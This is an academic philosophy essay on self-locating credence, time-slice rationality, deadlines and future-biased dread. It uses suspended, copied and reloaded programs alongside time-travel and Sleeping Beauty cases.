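Schwarz's rule connects a subject's beliefs at one moment to its beliefs at the moment before. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend time-slice rationality, a view that allows no such direct connection. As Builes explains it, your past opinions affect what you ought to believe now only as evidence, in the same way as other people's opinions. Part of the motivation is that we shouldn't have to solve puzzles about personal identity before we can work out what someone ought to believe.

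This view allows the same answer about the pause. The restored program has a record of the fair coin and of its own last step, and that evidence is enough to support a credence of 1/2 in each hour, even if the program treats the record as a note from somebody else. So the pause doesn't by itself show that rational credence must follow a personal order.

Schwarz thinks the view that you should believe only what your present evidence supports breaks down when evidence deteriorates. He imagines you building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat and switching it on. If your evidence is now neutral about which of the two you are, the view implies that you should start to doubt that you ever went to school. Schwarz replies that before you switched the duplicate on, you were sure you were an ordinary person, and nothing you have learned since counts against that. But he admits in *Dynamic rationality*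 that he doesn't think he has convinced anyone that his rule is correct, and he says most philosophers don't seem to believe in norms that connect past beliefs directly to present ones.

Programs make it harder to say which earlier beliefs are a subject's own. If one process keeps running while an operator starts a copy elsewhere, the case resembles the brain in the vat. If the operator stops the program and loads its saved state twice, neither run has a better claim to be the original. Under Schwarz's rule, the saved state then has two successors. They must divide its credence between them, because together they can't inherit more than it had, but neither has to be the same person as before.

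Suppose the operator saves the program after step 500 and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the operator runs the saved state only in the morning. If it lands tails, the operator runs it in the morning and runs the same saved state again in the afternoon. Schwarz's example, in which a machine teleports a man to one moon or to two, has the same structure. If the program divides the tails credence evenly, then at step 501 it should give 1/2 to heads and morning, 1/4 to tails and morning, and 1/4 to tails and afternoon. If it then learns that it is morning, its credence in heads rises to 2/3.

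The speed of the afternoon run makes no difference to this calculation. If that run were nine times as slow, sampling evenly over hours would give the afternoon more credence than the morning in the tails world, but the pushing rule would still divide the credence at the point where the two runs diverge, before either has taken any time. Schwarz does allow uneven divisions, for instance when one successor is a more doubtful continuation than the other, so someone could try to weight the runs by their length. But a run's length seems a poor reason to think that its first step is more likely to be one's own.

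Rules that ignore the path from one center to the next have trouble with such cases. Schwarz includes an earlier proposal by Meacham among the rules that first update credences about whole worlds and only then locate the subject within them. Suppose that on tails one run sees a red light and the other a blue one, while on heads the single run sees red or blue with equal chance. The program sees red. A rule of this kind excludes only the worlds where nobody sees red, which leaves

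tails: 1/2

heads, red light: 1/4

so the credence in tails rises to 2/3. It would have risen to 2/3 if the light had been blue, too. The program could know in advance that it was going to become more confident in tails, whatever it saw. On Schwarz's rule, seeing red also excludes the tails run that sees blue, and the credence in tails stays at 1/2.

He turns this into a guaranteed loss. Before the toss, the program would think it fair to win $3 on heads and lose $3 on tails. After seeing either color, it would think it fair to win $2 on tails and lose $4 on heads. Together, the bets cost the program $1 however the coin lands.

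Builes argues that a believer in time-slice rationality should adopt a rule equivalent to Meacham's, and so faces the same objection. One possible reply is that different time-slices make the two bets. Two strangers with different opinions can also accept bets that together guarantee a loss, without either being irrational. This reply is consistent, but it implies that nothing is wrong with a program that can predict which way its opinion will move and lets it move anyway.

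### When the count is lost

A program that followed the pushing rule from its first step would never have to choose between 1/10 and 1/2. It would be certain at first that it was at step 1, then that it was at step 2, and so on, however fast the machine ran. A program that has no idea which step it is at has either lost information about its position or started without any.

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) considers what a subject should do when it can't avoid losing information. In his simplest version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, but overnight an experimenter puts her back into the state she woke in on Monday. She knows about the plan. Ideally she would be certain each day which day it was, but the reset means she must have the same credence on both mornings. If she were certain on both mornings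 that it was Monday, her inaccuracy, on the squared measure Builes uses, would be 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. With a credence of 1/2, it would be 1/4 on each day. Schwarz thinks she should give the two days equal credence, because every occasion on which she has the resulting credence should count equally.

If we extend this rule to the program and treat each step as one such occasion, the program should assign credence 1/2 to being in the first half. The rule counts how many times a credence occurs and ignores how long it lasts. Someone who weights moments by hours could object that a false belief that lasts 65 seconds is worse than one that lasts seven. But the program takes only one step in either interval, so it draws no more conclusions from the false belief when it lasts longer.

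## Which time do action, dread and relief depend on?

Once a subject has divided its credence among its possible positions, it has to decide what to do, and it may dread some of what lies ahead. Deadlines seem to make external time the important one for action, because they arrive at the same external time however slow the subject is. Dread and relief seem to follow personal time, at least when it differs from external time.

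### Deadlines

Perry (1979) points out in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* that the professor's belief that the meeting starts at noon explains his leaving only if he also believes that it is noon now. If he thought it was 5 p.m., his belief about the meeting wouldn't explain why he left. Knowing his own age to the minute wouldn't help him either, unless he also knew how old he would be when the meeting began.

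A program can be in the same position. Suppose it completes 100 steps an hour, was at step 1,000 at noon, and has to submit a bid by 5 p.m. It is now at step 1,300, and can write a careful bid in 150 steps or a quick one in 20. It can't tell whether an operator suspended it for an hour and a half since noon.

| | No suspension | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Time at step 1,300 | 3:00 | 4:30 |
| Careful bid ready | 4:30 | 6:00 |
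| Quick bid ready | 3:12 | 4:42 |

The step count is the same in both columns, but the program should write the careful bid in one case and the quick bid in the other. Suppose a careful bid is worth 10, a quick one is worth 6, and a late one is worth 0, and the program assigns a suspension a probability of one half. The careful bid has an expected value of 5 and the quick one 6, so the program should write the quick one. If it could check a clock first, it would get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8.

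This is a good argument that the program needs to know the external time, but only because the deadline is external. Suppose instead that the operator has paid for 1,400 steps and will delete the program after the last one, whenever that comes. At step 1,300 the program has 100 steps left, so it can't finish the careful bid, and it couldn't learn this from a clock showing 3:00. A time traveler who takes a tablet every eight hours is in a similar position. If she crosses a century in an hour, by the calendar she has missed more than 100,000 doses, but her body is due for the next one in seven hours at most. Timely action depends on whichever process the subject has to keep up with, which for most of us is usually an external one.

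### "Thank goodness that's over"

In 1959 the philosopher Arthur Prior drew attention to the remark "Thank goodness that's over," which someone might make on leaving an exam. She may have known for weeks that the exam would end at noon on Friday, but this gave her no relief on Thursday. She is relieved that the exam is behind her, which is a fact about her own position.

Lewis extends his account of belief to desire, and he adapts Prior's case to the chore of graduate admissions. A time-slice of him in the middle of the work wants to be one of the later slices, after the work is over. It need not want the history of the world to be different, since that history may already include the end of the work.

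"After" can mean later in personal time or later in external time. Suppose Lewis finishes reading admissions files in March and travels back to January, before the work has begun. In external time, all of the work is still ahead of him. He will presumably still be relieved, because another stage of him has to do it.

Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, uses cases like this to ask which time our preferences follow. Most of us are future-biased. Other things being equal, we would rather have our pains behind us and our pleasures ahead. In Derek Parfit's example, you wake in hospital unable to remember whether you have had your operation. Either it took ten hours yesterday or it will take one hour tomorrow. Many people would hope for the ten hours yesterday.

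Karhu then adds time travel. In one case, you will travel tomorrow to the year 1350 and suffer ten hours of excruciating pain there. This pain is centuries in the external past, but Karhu expects you to dread it as much as ten hours of pain tomorrow in the present day. In the reverse case, you suffered the ten hours in your youth and have since moved to the fourteenth century, so the pain is now in the external future. Karhu finds that this hardly makes it matter more, though he admits slight discomfort at the thought that it will, in a way, come again.

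Kristie Miller independently developed a similar argument, as Karhu notes. In one of her cases, you can travel back 300 years either tomorrow or the day after. If you leave tomorrow, a filling will expand on the way and you will need three hours of painful dentistry when you arrive. Miller predicts that you will wait a day and will think it unreasonable not to. If pains in the external past did not matter, you would have no reason to wait. In a second case, if you wait, you will need equally painful dentistry before you leave. Miller expects you to be indifferent, but if a pain mattered even slightly less because it was in the external past, you should prefer to have the dentistry 300 years ago.

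These arguments rest on predicted reactions to journeys that may be impossible. Karhu replies that we can still ask about our attitudes to such journeys. This seems fair, since the question is what we care about, not what could happen.

The cases also challenge Prior's conclusion. He took remarks like "Thank goodness that's over" to show that some facts are irreducibly tensed, so that being past is more than being earlier than some other event. But the pain in 1350 is past in that sense too, and its being past gives the traveler no relief. Someone who shares Prior's view could reply that if time really passes, no one can travel into the past.

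Conitzer (2020), in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, describes a view on which, if one time is specially present, so is one person's perspective. A friend's breakfast in Australia may be happening now, but it is no more present in this special way than yesterday's wait at airport security. In one version, a metaphorical spotlight follows a single individual through life. It could presumably follow a traveler who leaves tomorrow for 1350, so that her pain there would still be to come. Conitzer argues that time travel is a much less serious problem for such a view than for the usual one. However, the view implies that one person in the universe is privileged, which few philosophers have been willing to accept.

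### What people say in surveys

Researchers have confirmed that people are future-biased in ordinary cases. Shardlow and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, describe studies in which people imagined being astronauts who weren't sure whether the ship had served their most disliked meal yesterday or would serve it tomorrow. Most hoped it had been yesterday. In similar studies that varied the number of bad events, most people still preferred ten in the past to one in the future.

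A survey by Latham, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Future bias in action*, comes closer to the time-travel cases. They recruited 1,462 people in the United States and analyzed the answers of the 743 who passed their checks. Participants imagined that aliens had abducted them and given them about 10,000 painful electric shocks over several days, too many to count. In half of the conditions, the number was already settled, and participants had either received 10,000 shocks with one to come or received more with none to come. In the other half, they could accept or refuse one final shock. An alien would then travel back a week to report the choice, so that the other aliens could give the right number of shocks. Refusing meant having had either one more shock in the past or 100 more.

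The table gives the percentage who favored having no further shock.

| Question | One more past shock | 100 more past shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Which would you hope for, if it is settled? | 76.2 | 69.0 |
| Which is it better to have, if it is settled? | 83.7 | 66.3 |
| Which would you choose? | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Which is the better choice? | 64.9 | 40.2 |

People were less future-biased when they could affect the past. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint, their average answer was 5.07 when they couldn't affect the past and 4.25 when they could. Even so, 60 percent said they would accept 100 past shocks to avoid one future shock.

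These results bear on a disagreement between Miller and Karhu about pains in the *personal* past. Miller suspects that such pains would matter to us if we could do something about them. Suppose you can't remember yesterday and are offered one unit of pain tomorrow. If you accept, someone will go back and make sure you had five units yesterday. If you refuse, you will have had seven. Miller tentatively predicts that you will accept, for a total of six. Karhu would refuse, and would even choose to have had seven hours of pain yesterday, rather than none, to avoid one hour in the future. The survey supports Karhu's view of what people would do, but is less clear on what they think they should do, since 53.3 percent thought it better to accept one shock to prevent 100. The large number of shocks may have blurred the choice, because an extra hundred added only 1 percent. Miller thinks smaller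 numbers might give a different result.

The survey can't show whether future bias follows personal or external time. Only the aliens travel, so the earlier shocks are in the participant's past by both measures. Latham and colleagues point out that someone who was going to travel into the past herself might well regard some experiences there as still to come. Asking people about Karhu's journey to 1350 would test this directly.

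### Why would dread follow personal time?

Karhu offers indirect evidence from a case without time travel. You are about to enter a deep freeze, and you will suffer ten hours of severe pain when you are revived. You will be unconscious throughout the freeze, and it will seem to you that no time has passed. Karhu predicts that, if we consider only the pain, almost everyone will be indifferent between a freeze of a day and one of a hundred years. Since we usually care how soon a pain will come, this suggests that we measure "soon" by personal time.

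The case also bears on how to measure personal time. If Karhu is right about our reactions, dread follows the larger processes that nearly stop in the ice, not the atomic processes that Lewis mentioned in his letter about freezing. For a program, dread would follow the program's steps rather than the hours it spends suspended.

Karhu explains future bias in terms of causal dependence. Suppose you learn that you will be vaporized tonight and that, by pure chance, an exact duplicate will appear in your bed. Many people would find this almost as bad as death, since nothing in the duplicate's life would depend on theirs. Now suppose you learn that you are the duplicate, and that somebody just like you was vaporized last night. That would be unsettling, but Karhu thinks it would be nowhere near as bad. He suggests that self-interested concern runs mainly from a stage to the later stages that depend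 on it.

He supports this with Parfit's case of a man, Wholly, whose brain is divided between two bodies, resulting in two people, Lefty and Righty. Wholly has reason to care about the future pains of both as if they were his own. If this concern were symmetric, Lefty should care as much about Wholly. Karhu adds the principle that someone with full concern of this kind for another person should weigh that person's interests about as heavily as that person does. Lefty should then care about Righty's coming pain about as much as his own, which is hard to believe. The principle is the weak point, because a defender of symmetry could say that Lefty should care how things went for Wholly before the operation without taking over all of Wholly's concerns about what would happen afterward. Karhu grants that the principle is open to dispute but thinks it would be surprising if it were false.

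If concern follows dependence, a step count can misrepresent what a program has reason to dread. Suppose a program can suffer, and its morning run goes through a painful fault at step 700. The operator repairs the fault, reloads the state saved after step 500 and runs the program again in the afternoon. At step 600 of the second run, the morning's pain is in the external past but has a higher step number than the present. The program has no reason to dread that pain, because its own step 700 will be painless. Relief also seems out of place if the afternoon run never went through the pain. At step 500 in the morning, though, the program did have reason to dread the pain. Dread here follows the branching order in which later states depend on earlier ones, which a single number can't express.

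This explanation also allows for a difference between our own pains and other people's. Parfit imagined hearing that his mother faced months of suffering before her death, and then learning that she had already suffered and died. He thought the correction would bring him no relief. If pains mattered less simply because they were in the external past, hers should too. Karhu can say that another person's stages don't come before or after one's own in the relevant order. The evidence that people feel as Parfit did is mixed, though. One study found no future bias about the experiences of others, but several later ones found that most participants were future-biased about them too.

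### Is one coordinate enough?

A center may need only one time coordinate, even if deadlines depend on external time and dread depends on personal time, because each center belongs to a possible world whose facts fix the other coordinate. In the world where the operator suspended the bidding program, step 1,300 comes at 4:30, and in the other world it comes at 3:00. A center that contains only the world and the step number therefore determines whether a careful bid would be late, so we can give each center its proper value and calculate as before. Similarly, a center that places the traveler on the day before her departure belongs to a world in which her pain in 1350 comes later in her life, so it can represent what she dreads.

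This reply is right when each coordinate picks out one stage, since the two formats are then relabellings of each other. It also shows that the argument from deadlines proves less than it seemed to. The program has to find out what time it is, but this can consist in ruling out a world. Similarly, we can accept that dread follows personal time without putting personal time in the center.

The reply fails when two stages share the coordinate we have kept. Suppose the traveler has a painful operation at forty and, at fifty, visits herself at thirty. As they talk, the younger has reason to dread the operation, and the older has reason to be relieved that it is over. Like the two Perrys, they share a center in the standard format. The world includes all the facts about the operation, but the center doesn't specify which of the two stages is meant, so the two together don't determine whether the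 operation is ahead or behind.

Step numbers fail in the same way for action. Suppose the restarted program sends its email at step 700 of each run, and the email has to go out by noon. If the two runs are one subject, "send it now" gets a single value at step 700, though sending the email is useful in the morning and pointless in the afternoon. Including both personal and external time in the center would solve this problem and the traveler's. It wouldn't help two copies that run in sync if only one has a customer waiting for an answer.

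The reply also assumes that there is a definite fact about the missing coordinate. There may be no such fact for a mind that runs on two processors. If personal time is only the order of dependence and a pain begins on one processor, then at a concurrent step on the other processor the pain is neither still to come nor already under way.
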